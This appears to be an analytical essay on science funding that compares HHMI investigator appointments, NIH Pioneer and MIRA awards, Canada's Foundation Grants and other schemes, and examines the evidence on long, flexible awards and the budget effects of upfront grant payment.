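The NIH's 2015 award shows how a funder can misjudge the trade-off between a grant's size and its length. By the formula, the average professor would accept a cut of about 8% for a grant 30% longer, but the NIH cut funding by 10% to 20%. Some researchers welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay off staff. The award also offered more flexibility and less paperwork, which the formula leaves out.

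### Trials with real grants

A better test would randomise the terms of real grants and follow the researchers for years. Myers and Tham considered this too expensive, since the median grant at the universities they surveyed was $300,000 over three years. By a rough calculation, detecting a two-percentage-point change in a choice that half of researchers make would take about 10,000 people in each group, or $6 billion in grants for two groups. Existing grants also vary too little to be a good substitute. Fewer than 1.5% of those that Myers and Tham examined ran for more than six years and were worth less than $1 million, roughly the terms a theorist might want.

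The cost is less of an obstacle for a large public funder, which would spend most of that money on research anyway. It could choose its grantees as usual and then draw lots for who gets four years and who gets seven. The trial could be much smaller if it tested a bigger change than a slightly later deadline, such as a promise not to cut support after poor early results. Yet Myers (2023) complained in *Experimentation at NIH* that the agency had still not taken up experiments on its own funding. Britain set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to run experiments on research funding. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the unit's early work includes tests of a system in which applicants review one another's proposals. Such tests can help a funder pick grantees, but they don't show how long to support those grantees or what to do when they fail.

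## Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grantees

Until a funder randomises real awards, evidence about long investigator awards has to come from comparing winners with non-winners. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay and colleagues, *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2011) is the best-known comparison. It studied 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and estimated that the appointment nearly doubled the number of very highly cited papers they went on to write. Advocates of funding people often rely on that figure. It probably overstates the effect of the award itself, though some of the study's other findings are harder to explain away.

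### The two schemes in the 1990s

HHMI's first appointments lasted three years for assistant professors, five for associate professors and seven for full professors. About 70% of the investigators in the study received five-year terms. Scientists could not apply. Universities nominated them, and each university had only a few nominations. A jury first narrowed the list, mostly on visible facts. It looked for NIH grants, which it took as a sign that the nominee could manage a laboratory, and for an influential paper without the nominee's former mentor as an author. It then looked closely at the remaining nominees' credentials and plans.

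At renewal, investigators submitted the five papers they considered most notable and a short proposal for the next five years, then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI. Half of the investigators had published at least 25 papers in their first five years, so the limit of five kept the number of papers from influencing the decision. The review took six weeks, while the NIH took at least three months to review a grant, and its panels often wanted substantial preliminary evidence.

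HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the remaining ones after the second. At those rates, about four in ten investigators lost their appointment by the end of the second term, so the award was much less secure than tenure. At the second review, each extra paper among the most cited 1% in the life sciences raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, and each extra paper of any kind raised it by about two. Neither made a measurable difference at the first review, which supports that review's reputation for being lax.

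Investigators who failed a review kept their funding for another two years, which gave them time to find other money without closing their laboratories. Someone with a five-year first term therefore had at least seven years of support. R01 funding stopped if the NIH did not renew the grant.

Azoulay and colleagues put the typical length of an R01 at three years. According to a long critique on the blog Nintil, R01s this short were already uncommon by 2011. The three-year figure came from grants that began between 1970 and 2002, so it suits the period of the study better than the present. Even on that figure, HHMI appointments were usually only two years longer than R01s. The larger differences were in what happened after failure and in how freely scientists could change course. On both, HHMI's rules came close to those that best encourage exploration in Manso's model.

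### Finding a comparison group

HHMI chooses people who are already exceptional, so the average NIH grantee is a poor comparison. HHMI's own runners-up would be a much better one, but Azoulay and colleagues did not know who they were. HHMI's reviewers also gave letter grades instead of precise scores, which ruled out comparing candidates just above a cut-off with those just below it.

The comparison group was 393 winners of five early-career prizes, the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen scholarships. The prize juries resemble HHMI's and also judge the scientist rather than a project. But they choose people in their first two years of running a laboratory, and the prize is a single grant worth about a third of an R01. Winners who wanted to continue in research still had to win other grants, mostly from the NIH.

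The Howard Hughes investigators and the prize winners had been out of graduate school for the same length of time, but the investigators already had stronger records when they were appointed. They had published an average of 33 papers, compared with 25 for the prize winners, and had 8.5 papers in the most cited 1%, compared with 3.7. They had also raised more money from the NIH, $1.5 million compared with $1.1 million.

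To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance, p, of an HHMI appointment from what was on record at the time, including influential papers, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They then weighted each prize winner by p/(1 − p), a method called propensity weighting. Among scientists with a 20% chance, there should be four prize winners for every investigator, so each prize winner counts as a quarter of a person. Among those with a 75% chance, there should be three investigators for every prize winner, so each prize winner counts as three people. This makes the two groups the same size at every level of p, so the weighted prize winners have roughly the same mix of records as the investigators.

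The comparison works only where the groups overlap. Azoulay and colleagues therefore excluded four investigators whose records were so strong that no prize winner resembled them, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, mostly because they had not yet published an influential paper from their own laboratory. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

Azoulay and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If investigators went from two top papers a year to four while prize winners went from one to two, the estimated effect of the award would be one paper a year, because the investigators gained two and the prize winners gained one. This removes any fixed advantage, such as lasting talent. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the award, which is doubtful here because the investigators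 had been unusually productive just before their appointment. They therefore preferred an estimate that combines the two methods, comparing the investigators' change in output between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006 with the change among the weighted prize winners.

### What the investigators published

The table shows how many more papers investigators published than prize winners under each method. The direct comparison adjusts for age, sex, degree and type of laboratory, but not for earlier success.

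| Papers published | Direct comparison | Propensity weighting | Difference-in-differences | Both methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% more | 25% more | 19% more | 39% more |
| Most cited 25% | 67% more | 36% more | 24% more | 31% more |
| Most cited 5% | 108% more | 67% more | 34% more | 55% more |
| Most cited 1% | 162% more | 126% more | 44% more | 97% more |

Azoulay and colleagues give the famous figure, at the bottom right, as 96% in one place and 97% in another. It is not very precise, since their standard error is compatible with anything from about 23% to about 215%. The result also depends on the method, and difference-in-differences alone gives 44%. Nintil prefers that lower figure because it considers the combined estimate more exposed to earlier trends. In fact plain difference-in-differences is more exposed, because it depends more heavily on the groups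 having been on the same path beforehand. The combined method exists to relax that assumption.

In every column, the gap is widest for the most cited 1% of papers. Investigators' output grew, and on the combined estimate a typical paper was also about 40% more likely to reach the top 1%. Researchers who only had more people in the laboratory would be expected to produce more papers of every kind, so this pattern is some evidence that the work itself changed.

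Azoulay and colleagues also counted failures, because scientists who take more risks should have more of them. They ranked each paper by citations among papers published the same year. A later paper was a "hit" if it ranked above all of the scientist's earlier papers and a "flop" if it ranked below all of them. Iva Greenwald, a biologist at Columbia University, became an investigator in 1994. Her least cited paper before then ranked at the 52nd percentile. Three of her later papers ranked at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles and counted as flops, while three others were in the top 1% and counted as hits.

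Azoulay and colleagues report that HHMI investigators had 35% more flops than prize winners, and they consider this hard to reconcile with the view that HHMI simply picks scientists who would have succeeded anyway. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. Before any adjustment, scientists in both groups averaged about 3.5 flops, and the difference appears only after adjusting for each scientist's earlier worst paper and other characteristics. Investigators also had more chances to flop. In the weighted comparisons, they published about 25% more papers and had 31% to 37% more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped was only slightly higher. As Greenwald's case shows, a flop by a scientist this successful can be an ordinary paper.

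The direction of investigators' research is a more direct sign of exploration. The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with keywords from a fixed vocabulary, which show how recently a topic entered the literature and how far a scientist has moved from earlier topics. Of the keywords on investigators' later papers, 8.5% had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for prize winners. Investigators also used slightly newer keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work. All these differences are small. The 0.027 difference in keyword age is almost certainly a proportion, which is about seven months on an average age of 23 years. Nintil reads it as 0.027 years, which would be negligible, but a sample of this size could not measure keyword age to within a few days.

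For three years after appointment, investigators and weighted prize winners published at about the same rate, and the prize winners may briefly have had more papers in the top 5%. The investigators moved ahead only after four to five years. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators whether they had needed time to retool. Some had waited for their first renewal before branching out, while others had been eager to start on a new disease, organism or discipline.

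Most investigators faced their first review at about five years, when the gap between them and NIH grantees had barely appeared. A panel that judged them on citations would have had little evidence, and might have dismissed people whose best work was still to come. A funder that evaluated such a scheme after three years would have concluded that it had no effect.

### Selection

HHMI may have chosen scientists who were about to do their best work anyway. Capecchi, who was not among the 73 but was the kind of scientist HHMI was looking for, did his risky early work on gene targeting with NIH money. HHMI appointed him only after the method had begun to prove itself. Anyone who compared his later career with an ordinary grantee's would credit HHMI with much that the NIH had paid for.

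Azoulay and colleagues have several replies. They interviewed senior HHMI administrators to learn what the jury valued, and built those criteria into their estimates. They also compared changes over time, which removes lasting differences between people, such as conscientiousness. The two groups had worked on equally novel topics before appointment, which suggests that HHMI had not selected habitual explorers. Since similar people sit on the HHMI and NIH juries, they think it unlikely that HHMI's would be better at spotting scientists eager to change direction, though they admit they cannot rule this out.

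The last reply is the weakest because a prize jury sees scientists who have barely started their own laboratories, while the HHMI jury saw several more years of work and read each nominee's plans. A nominee about to move from yeast to mice would probably have said so in those plans, but their earlier papers would not have shown it. The jury therefore had information about future work that past citation counts don't capture.

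Nintil makes a related objection, that the model predicting who gets an appointment has a fit of only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. This suggests that the jury relied mostly on things the model leaves out. The poor fit is a problem because the jury read papers and plans, and presumably learned something from them about who would succeed. If HHMI had instead drawn its investigators by lot from the best nominees, the fit would also have been poor, but the comparison would have been excellent.

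Nintil compares the prize winners to fund managers with a few years of excellent returns, some of whom are skilled and some lucky. Past returns alone do not distinguish the two. Propensity weighting gives the most weight to prize winners with the best records, some of whom were lucky. If the HHMI jury could tell luck from skill, the lucky prize winners' output would later decline while the investigators kept theirs up, and a gap would open even if HHMI funding had no effect. Nintil notes that the prize winners' output of top papers did decline, and that the study does not explain why.

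The timing counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If the prize winners' earlier success had been luck, their output should have fallen fairly soon, but they kept pace for three years. Papers already in progress could have hidden a decline for a while, but probably not for four or five years. A slower kind of selection fits the data better. The jury may have recognised scientists whose ideas would take several years to produce results, in which case the gap would have opened late even without HHMI's money.

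Nintil also notes that the most successful investigator ended up with 144 papers in the top 1%, while the best of the 393 prize winners had 38. This comparison has little bearing on the main estimates, because that investigator was probably one of the four whom Azoulay and colleagues left out. It does show how far an HHMI investigator can surpass a group of prize-winning scientists of the same age.

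Adjusting for the information on record cut the raw gap in top papers from 162% to 126%, 97% or 44%, depending on the method. Adjusting for the jury's extra information would probably cut it further, but nobody can measure by how much. Nintil concludes that the data are compatible with the headline figure but not strong enough to support it, and suggests analysing the text of the scientists' earlier papers to predict appointments better. More than 400 papers had cited the study by then, and Nintil found none that tried to challenge it. A comparison with the nominees whom HHMI narrowly rejected would be more convincing than any further adjustment to the comparison with prize winners.

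### Money, prestige and trainees

Even if selection explains none of the gap, the award could have worked simply by giving good scientists more money, in which case its rules would matter much less. HHMI investigators won less from the NIH over their careers than the prize winners did ($4.3 million compared with $5.2 million), but they also had HHMI's research budget. HHMI's policy, *Funding Arrangements with Nonprofit, Individual, and Governmental Sources*, lets universities accept outside money for the laboratories it funds. Nintil gives the example of Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, who became an HHMI investigator in 2018 and won R01s in 2019 and 2020.

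Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the award made scientists more productive or just let them produce more by giving them more money. Per dollar, investigators published no more papers than NIH grantees. A rough calculation suggests that their lead in top papers might also disappear per dollar. Nintil puts a recent HHMI appointment at about $1 million a year. If an appointment in the 1990s was worth half that, twelve years of it would add $6 million to an investigator's $4.3 million from the NIH, for a total about twice what a prize winner received. Investigators produced about twice as many top papers as prize winners, so the two groups would have produced about the same number per dollar.

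Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso reply that cost per paper is the wrong measure if good ideas are scarce, since spending the same money on more scientists might yield more papers but no more breakthroughs. They also cite the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who found that winning an R01 had little effect on a scientist's citations. Azoulay and his colleagues warn, however, that this may not apply to scientists like those in their own study. The changes in topics are also harder to attribute to money, because a richer laboratory could have simply done more of the same work. The professors whom Myers and Tham surveyed said they would use larger grants mainly to expand their existing projects.

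Between 2003 and 2008, the Howard Hughes investigators applied for an average of 3.2 R01s, compared with 5.1 for the prize winners, and reviewers gave the investigators' applications worse scores. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that NIH reviewers penalise exploratory work, but they also mention that scientists with secure funding may put less effort into their applications. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them using the scores.

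Prestige is another possible cause, as other scientists may cite a paper more often because its author has become an HHMI investigator. Azoulay and two other colleagues tested this on papers that investigators had published before their appointment, whose content the award could not have changed. The journalist Bob Grant reports in *The HHMI Bump* that they compared more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators with an equal number by other researchers. Each pair had the same citation history until the appointment. Afterwards, the investigators' papers received 12% more citations than expected. The effect was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, and it was also larger for younger scientists with less established reputations.

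A small increase in citations can move many papers over a high threshold, so *Incentives and Creativity* is too quick to treat the effect of prestige as too small to matter. If the number of papers with more than x citations falls in proportion to 1/x², a common approximation for highly cited papers, then 12% more citations for every paper would put about 25% more papers above any given threshold (1.12² ≈ 1.25). Prestige alone would then explain a sizeable part of a 44% gap in top papers and a smaller part of a 97% gap. New papers might benefit even more, because editors and referees know about the appointment when they judge them. But prestige should start to work at once, and the gap in top papers took four to five years to open. Prestige also gives a scientist no obvious reason to change topics.

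HHMI laboratories may also have attracted better students and postdoctoral researchers. The 73 investigators trained 83 people who later won one of the five early-career prizes, or about 1.1 each, while the 393 prize winners trained 90, or about 0.2 each. Azoulay and colleagues accept that talented trainees with a taste for exploration may have chosen HHMI laboratories. If so, a university that won an appointment would still benefit, but science as a whole would gain less, because some of the investigators' success would have come at the expense of other laboratories.

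They thought it less likely that explorers among the senior scientists had sought out HHMI, because universities made the nominations and each had only a few. Nintil answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated such people anyway. The original argument is now much weaker because scientists apply directly, as eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program seeks 20 researchers to support* (2019) describes. Much of the benefit of a long, flexible award that anyone can apply for may come from attracting people who already want to explore. A funder might be content with that, but it would have to recognise those people among the applicants.

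Of the 73 investigators, 59 had written papers with at least one of the prize winners. If these collaborations helped the prize winners, the study understates the effect of the award.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that HHMI's incentives probably explain the results, but because the rules came as a package, they cannot tell from their data which rules mattered. Appointments varied between three and seven years, but academic rank determined their length, so comparing short and long appointments would also have meant comparing junior and senior scientists.

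They also warn against reading the study as a case for reforming the NIH along HHMI's lines. HHMI appoints only scientists of exceptional promise, and less gifted scientists might use the same freedom less well. Its reviews take up a lot of eminent scientists' time, and the feedback could get worse if the program grew quickly. The NIH also has to spread its money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress, which is easier when it can point to a panel's verdict on a project. The agency does run a few smaller awards for selected scientists.

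### The programme in 2026

HHMI has since changed the programme, so the study is now a less reliable guide to it. The uniform seven-year term dates from 2018, when HHMI chose 19 scientists from 675 eligible applicants and promised each about $8 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. The previous group, in 2015, was 26 people who shared $153 million over five years. Each scientist received about $1.2 million a year in the 2015 group and $1.1 million in the 2018 group, so the reform lengthened the term without raising annual funding per scientist.

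Funding per investigator has grown since then. Tenn's *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced* reports that the 33 scientists who joined in the next round were each due about $9 million over seven years. For the latest group, GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* puts the figure at roughly $11 million each. HHMI accepted fewer than 3% of the nearly 1,000 eligible applicants for that group. It now holds competitions every five years, and the next one opens in September 2027 and closes in March 2028, according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*.

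Under HHMI policy, investigators must still spend at least 75% of their professional time on research. Selection and renewal also still depend largely on five articles, according to DORA's *Explore Resources*, a collection of good practice in research assessment. The scientist chooses these as their most significant articles from the past five to seven years.

HHMI's protection for investigators who fail a review has become more elaborate. Under its *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, last updated in May 2024, they keep their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years. Those who leave early can ask HHMI to donate up to $1.5 million of the remaining support to their university for their research. An investigator with at least two successful reviews can also ask to skip the next one and take a final period of up to five years instead. HHMI decides using the usual written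 materials, and the investigator cannot change their mind afterwards. The final period begins when the current term ends, so a scientist who passes two reviews and takes this option in a third seven-year term would have up to 26 years of support.

The largest change is in who can apply. In the 1990s, the typical new investigator was close to a tenure decision, about ten years after finishing a doctorate or medical degree. HHMI now sets no upper limit on career stage and requires at least seven years in an independent faculty position, so most applicants will have tenure or be very near it. The scientists for whom Azoulay and colleagues estimated large effects were younger, and many would no longer be eligible.

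## Other person-based awards in public science funding

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) result would carry more weight if other funders had found the same under similar rules. Public agencies have tried similar schemes. The NIH gives one award to individual scientists with bold ideas and another that supports a laboratory's whole programme of research, and Canada ran a seven-year scheme for research leaders before closing it. None of these schemes has been studied as carefully as HHMI's, and much of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves.

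### The Pioneer Award

In 2004 the NIH began giving Director's Pioneer Awards, worth $500,000 a year for five years. Applicants wrote a short essay instead of the detailed plan that an R01 requires, and finalists were interviewed. The judges considered both the person and the boldness of the idea.

*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) followed the 35 scientists who won the award in its first three years. It used paper and citation counts and expert reviews to assess whether their research had unusually high impact and whether its methods were highly innovative. It compared the Pioneers with 35 matched R01 grants and the scientists who held them, random sets of R01s that cost about as much as the Pioneer awards, a group of HHMI investigators, and Pioneer finalists who did not win.

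The finalists are the most useful of these comparison groups because they had impressed the same judges as the winners. The HHMI study had no such runners-up. The Pioneers did as well as or better than both the finalists and the matched R01 holders. Taken together, the Pioneer awards also did as well as or better than R01s of the same total cost on citation measures, which partly answers the objection that the winners simply had more money.

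"As well as or better than" covers everything from a tie to a clear win, though, and 35 people are too few for a precise answer. A handful of scientists write a large share of the most cited papers. The most successful HHMI investigator in the earlier study had 144 top papers, and one such person would add four papers to the average of a group of 35. Such variation could easily hide a real advantage of 30% or 40%, or a real disadvantage.

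The HHMI investigators did as well as or better than the Pioneers on every measure. This could be because renewable appointments work better than a single five-year award, or because of selection alone. HHMI picks people who have already produced striking results, while the Pioneer judges chose people partly for their ideas.

### One grant for a whole laboratory

In 2015, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, launched the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which pays for everything a laboratory does within the institute's field. In return, the scientist gives up all other NIGMS grants. According to Genes to Genomes' *mixed feelings about mira*, a MIRA lasts five years, compared with four for most of the institute's R01s, and NIGMS promised that at renewal it would generally raise or lower the budget according to performance rather than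 end support entirely. However, a scientist with several R01s would probably receive less money under a MIRA.

That promise resembles the commitment in Manso's model, and the first renewals suggest that NIGMS has largely kept it. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) reports the share of renewal applications funded in the 2021 financial year.

| Applicants for renewal | R01 | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 86% |
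| Established investigators | 48% | 94% |
| Early-career investigators renewing their first grant | 33% | 72% |

The difference is large for a young scientist. If these rates applied at every renewal and nobody who failed could try again, a five-year grant with a 72% chance of renewal would last about 18 years on average (5/0.28), and a four-year grant with a 33% chance would last about six (4/0.67). Real careers differ less than this because people reapply and win other grants.

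The renewal rates measure how secure the funding is, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the work. *MIRA at three years*, published by the American Society for Cell Biology before the first renewals, reported that NIGMS intended to keep success rates for MIRA renewals above those for R01s. The 94% rate also comes from an unusual group, because in the first two years established scientists could apply only if they already held two NIGMS R01s or one worth more than $400,000 a year.

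NIGMS has also compared how much the two groups publish. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) reports results that Jon Lorsch, the institute's director, presented that May. Established MIRA holders published more papers a year than matched R01 holders, and the difference was statistically significant. Early-career scientists from the first MIRA cohorts also published more often than their R01 counterparts, but those from recent cohorts did not. Robinson-Hamm points out that the recent cohorts had less time to publish.

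A delay would fit the HHMI study, where the gap took four to five years to appear. But the early winners may also have been a stronger group, because NIGMS funded 29% of early-career MIRA applications in the first two years and 42% from 2019 onwards.

The typical early-career MIRA also provided 19% more money than the typical early-career R01, at $250,000 a year in direct costs compared with $210,000. In a related comparison of how often the two groups applied for other grants, NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* matched established scientists on race or ethnicity, gender, time since their first R01 and average NIGMS funding, but not on past publications. It did not match early-career scientists, and compared the MIRA holders with all early-career R01 holders. If the publication study used the same groups, it controlled for much less than Azoulay and colleagues did.

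MIRA holders applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH than R01 holders did, which NIGMS takes as a sign that they spend less time on applications. HHMI investigators also applied for fewer. This might also mean that the scientists could manage on one grant, which would be another benefit, but it isn't evidence that they used the time for riskier work. None of these comparisons looked at whether MIRA holders changed topics or failed more often.

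NIGMS was also assessing a scheme it wanted to expand, with a target of having at least 60% of its R01-type grant holders on MIRA by 2025. NIGMS (2024) argued that MIRA was the best choice for most eligible scientists and invited department chairs who disagreed to get in touch. The institute had a good point about money. Chairs often preferred R01s because a scientist could hold several, but in 2014 only 16% of the institute's R01 holders had more than one. Excluding those who later moved to MIRA, 40% of that group still had at least two after two years, and 8% did after nine.

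### Why Canada stopped

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the country's main public funder of health research, went further than the NIH in judging the person. Its Foundation Grants ran for up to seven years and were meant to give successful researchers the flexibility to follow new lines of inquiry. In the first of the competition's two stages, reviewers' view of the applicant's calibre made up 75% of the score. The second stage assessed the research programme.

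CIHR announced the end of its Foundation Grant program in April 2019. CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program* compares the program's applicants between 2014 and 2018 with its winners, and does the same for the agency's project grants.

| Group | Foundation Grant applicants | Foundation Grant holders | Project grant applicants | Project grant holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
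| Women | 33.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Researchers outside Canada's 15 large research universities | 9.7% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| Clinical researchers | 18.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| Biomedical researchers | 60.3% | 69.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |

The figures for women exclude the extra places that CIHR created to correct the imbalance. Based on these shares, women who applied for a Foundation Grant were about two-thirds as likely to win as men, and applicants outside the 15 large universities were a fifth as likely to win as those inside them. Foundation Grant winners were also considerably older than the applicants. For project grants, success rates were slightly higher at large universities and almost the same across sex and age.

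The gap between men and women arose in the first stage, where reviewers judged the applicant. Women's relative success did not change in the second stage, where reviewers judged the research. CIHR invited more women to the second stage and trained reviewers about unconscious bias, but had to correct the results again in each of the last two competitions. It decided not to keep making these corrections indefinitely.

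Some of these differences were bound to appear, because a scheme for proven leaders favours people with long records, who tend to be older and to work at large universities. CIHR's figures do not show whether the winners deserved their grants, and age may explain part of the gap between men and women. But the project grants drew on a similar pool of applicants, so judging people rather than projects evidently mattered a good deal.

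CIHR's *Message from the President* (2019) gives two further reasons. CIHR had hoped the scheme would reduce the burden on reviewers, but it had not, and its review process did not fit the agency's renewed commitment to meeting face to face. A committee CIHR set up to review the scheme had recommended keeping it with significant changes, but the governing council voted unanimously to end it. Some scientists objected. In its June 2019 *Message from the President*, CIHR acknowledged a collective letter with suggestions for a replacement, and complained that several of the people listed had not known their names were on it.

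CIHR's reasons all concern who won and how much work the reviewing took, not whether seven years of freedom led to better research. Its decision is therefore evidence about selection and doesn't count against Manso's model or the HHMI result. A funder that chooses people mainly on their records will tend to choose people whom earlier funders and employers have already favoured. That was acceptable for HHMI, which wanted a few dozen exceptional scientists, but not for CIHR, which had promised to support leaders across all of health research.

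### Freedom without a competition

Japanese universities have traditionally given professors regular block funding, which they receive without competing for it and can spend on research of their choice. The government also awards project grants competitively. In 2018 Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh compared papers funded each way. They judged novelty by how unusually a paper combined earlier work, and found that papers with competitive project funding were more novel on average.

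Competitive funding was associated with more novel work than block funding on average, which suggests that freedom alone is not enough to produce exploration. This advantage held for senior researchers and for men, but among junior researchers and women, block funding was associated with more novel work. Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers are less open to new ideas from people with low status, who learn to propose safer ones. Researchers did not receive the two kinds of money at random, and competitions may attract people who already have unusual ideas, so the averages are weaker evidence of the funding's effect than the differences between groups.

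The European Research Council gives five-year grants meant for high-risk research. In 2022 Reinhilde Veugelers, Wang and Paula Stephan studied what its applicants published before and after applying, again using novelty as a sign of risk. Applicants with a history of novel work were less likely to win, and the penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The penalty held even among applicants who had written very highly cited papers. Among senior scientists, winning did not lead to more novel work than losing did.

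This result is the clearest conflict with the HHMI study. HHMI investigators changed topics somewhat more than prize winners did, whereas senior European winners with five years of generous money did not become more adventurous. HHMI's first review was lenient, but when a European grant ends, the winner has to enter a new competition against everyone else. If the threat of that competition discourages risk, five years may not be long enough for winners to stop worrying about it. That explanation fits Ederer and Manso's laboratory result, but nobody has tested it on these two groups.

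The NIH also provides long-term funding for people in its own laboratories. Senior investigators there do not apply for grants. Instead, outside scientists review their past work, usually every four years. One comparison covers 1,594 of these in-house projects, started between 2009 and 2019, and 97,054 NIH grants to universities and other institutions. Per dollar, the outside grants produced more papers and citations, while the in-house projects did better at producing work that later clinical studies cited. Matching each in-house project to outside grants with a similar topic and investigator gave the same pattern.

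Outside grants look cheap partly because universities pay some of the costs, including much of the student labour. The in-house advantage in clinical citations does not seem to come from doing more research on people, since long in-house projects did less of it than long outside ones. A better explanation may be that the NIH can hire scientists whose interests match its mission. The pattern also fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument about measurement, because scientists who depend on grant panels have the most reason to produce what panels count. The comparison did not measure how novel the work was, so it has little bearing on exploration.

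Across these schemes, including HHMI, the Pioneer Award and MIRA, scientists whom a funder chose and then left free to direct their own research have mostly done at least as well on citations as scientists on project grants. In all three, though, the funder selected the scientists, and only the Pioneer evaluation compared them with rejected finalists. The HHMI and European studies disagree on whether freedom makes scientists take more risks, and the Pioneer evaluation, in which experts judged how innovative the work was, is too small to settle the question. The studies also conflict on which groups are disadvantaged when reviewers choose. In Canada, women did worse when reviewers judged the person but not when they judged the project. In Japan, women and junior researchers did less novel work under project competitions.

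### Paying for years in advance

Every long award commits money that the funder could otherwise give to someone else in later years. The NIH normally pays for a grant one year at a time, so a four-year grant takes one year's cost from each of four annual budgets. Berg compares this to a mortgage in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. About three-quarters of the NIH's grant money is already committed when a new financial year begins.

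In 2025 the NIH began paying for many more grants in full at the start. To see how this affects new awards, suppose an agency has 400 units to spend each year, and every grant costs one unit a year for four years. If it pays annually, it can start 100 grants a year and keep 400 running. The table shows what happens if it switches all new grants to upfront payment at once.

| Year after the switch | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
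|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 25 | 325 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 275 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 75 | 250 |
| 4 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 250 |
| 5 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 325 |
| 6 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 375 |
| 7 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 400 |

The agency awards 150 fewer new grants over three years and then returns to its old rate. At the lowest point it has 250 grants running instead of 400. The loss may still be permanent for a laboratory that needed a grant in the first year.

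The NIH argues that the change will stop old commitments from tying up each new budget. The table supports this, since by the fourth year the agency can spend its whole budget on new work. Berg accepts part of the argument but sees little benefit for scientists. He says the NIH already renews 98% to 99% of continuing grants from year to year, so upfront payment adds hardly any security. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* notes that the NIH usually pays for later years but has no legal obligation to do so. That practice is less reassuring after 2025, when the agency delayed and terminated many grants. But Berg also notes that the money stays in the Treasury until the scientist spends it, so it is unclear how much safer an upfront grant would be.

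The share of the NIH's new project grants paid upfront rose from about 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Most of the increase came in the last three months of the financial year, when the agency had fallen behind and needed to commit its budget quickly. AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) found that R01s, which the NIH had rarely paid upfront, received 42% of the upfront funding that year.

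NIH made 19% fewer competitive awards (new grants and competing renewals) in 2025. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, and the funding rate for early-career applicants dropped from 26% to 19%. NIH officials acknowledged that upfront payment had probably contributed. More people had also applied, and that year's delays and terminations make it hard to say how much each cause contributed.

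Congress then limited upfront payment in 2026 to the 2025 level. In January 2026 Berg estimated that even with this limit, upfront payment would reduce the number of new and competing project grants by about 970, roughly a tenth, and that the NIH would need a 4% larger budget to avoid the loss. In October the AAMC reported that the agency had made 15,680 competitive awards in 2026, only 2% fewer than in 2024.

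Berg could still be right despite that recovery, because his 970 is a shortfall against what the same budget could have bought with less upfront payment, and the AAMC's total also covers other kinds of grant. Two facts may help explain why the damage was smaller than a full switch would cause. More than half of the project grants that the NIH paid upfront in 2026 were R21s, which are small, two-year exploratory grants, and paying for one in full takes only one extra year's money. The NIH had also already paid for some 2025 grants in full, which left more of the 2026 budget free, consistent with the table. The administration has proposed paying upfront for all competitive project grants in 2027, which would be much closer to the example.

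The same arithmetic applies to any funder that promises long awards, whether or not it pays upfront. A funder with seven-year awards in a steady state can direct only a seventh of its budget to new people each year. Canada's last round of Foundation Grants committed $81 million to 28 researchers, an average of $2.9 million each over seven years, according to CIHR's *Foundation Grant*. A scientist who started a laboratory the following year could not compete for that money until the awards ran out. Manso's model has only one researcher, so it leaves out this drawback.

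### Early winners and interrupted laboratories

Long awards have a greater downside if their winners would have kept winning anyway. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He meant that recognised scientists gain more credit, money and collaborators than their current work deserves.

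The best evidence that winning one grant leads to more funding later comes from the Netherlands. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared early-career applicants who had scored just above the line for a grant with those just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, so which applicants won was close to random. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants. A funder that chooses people by their past grants, as HHMI's jury did when it looked for NIH funding, would therefore be rewarding some of them for a narrow win years earlier.

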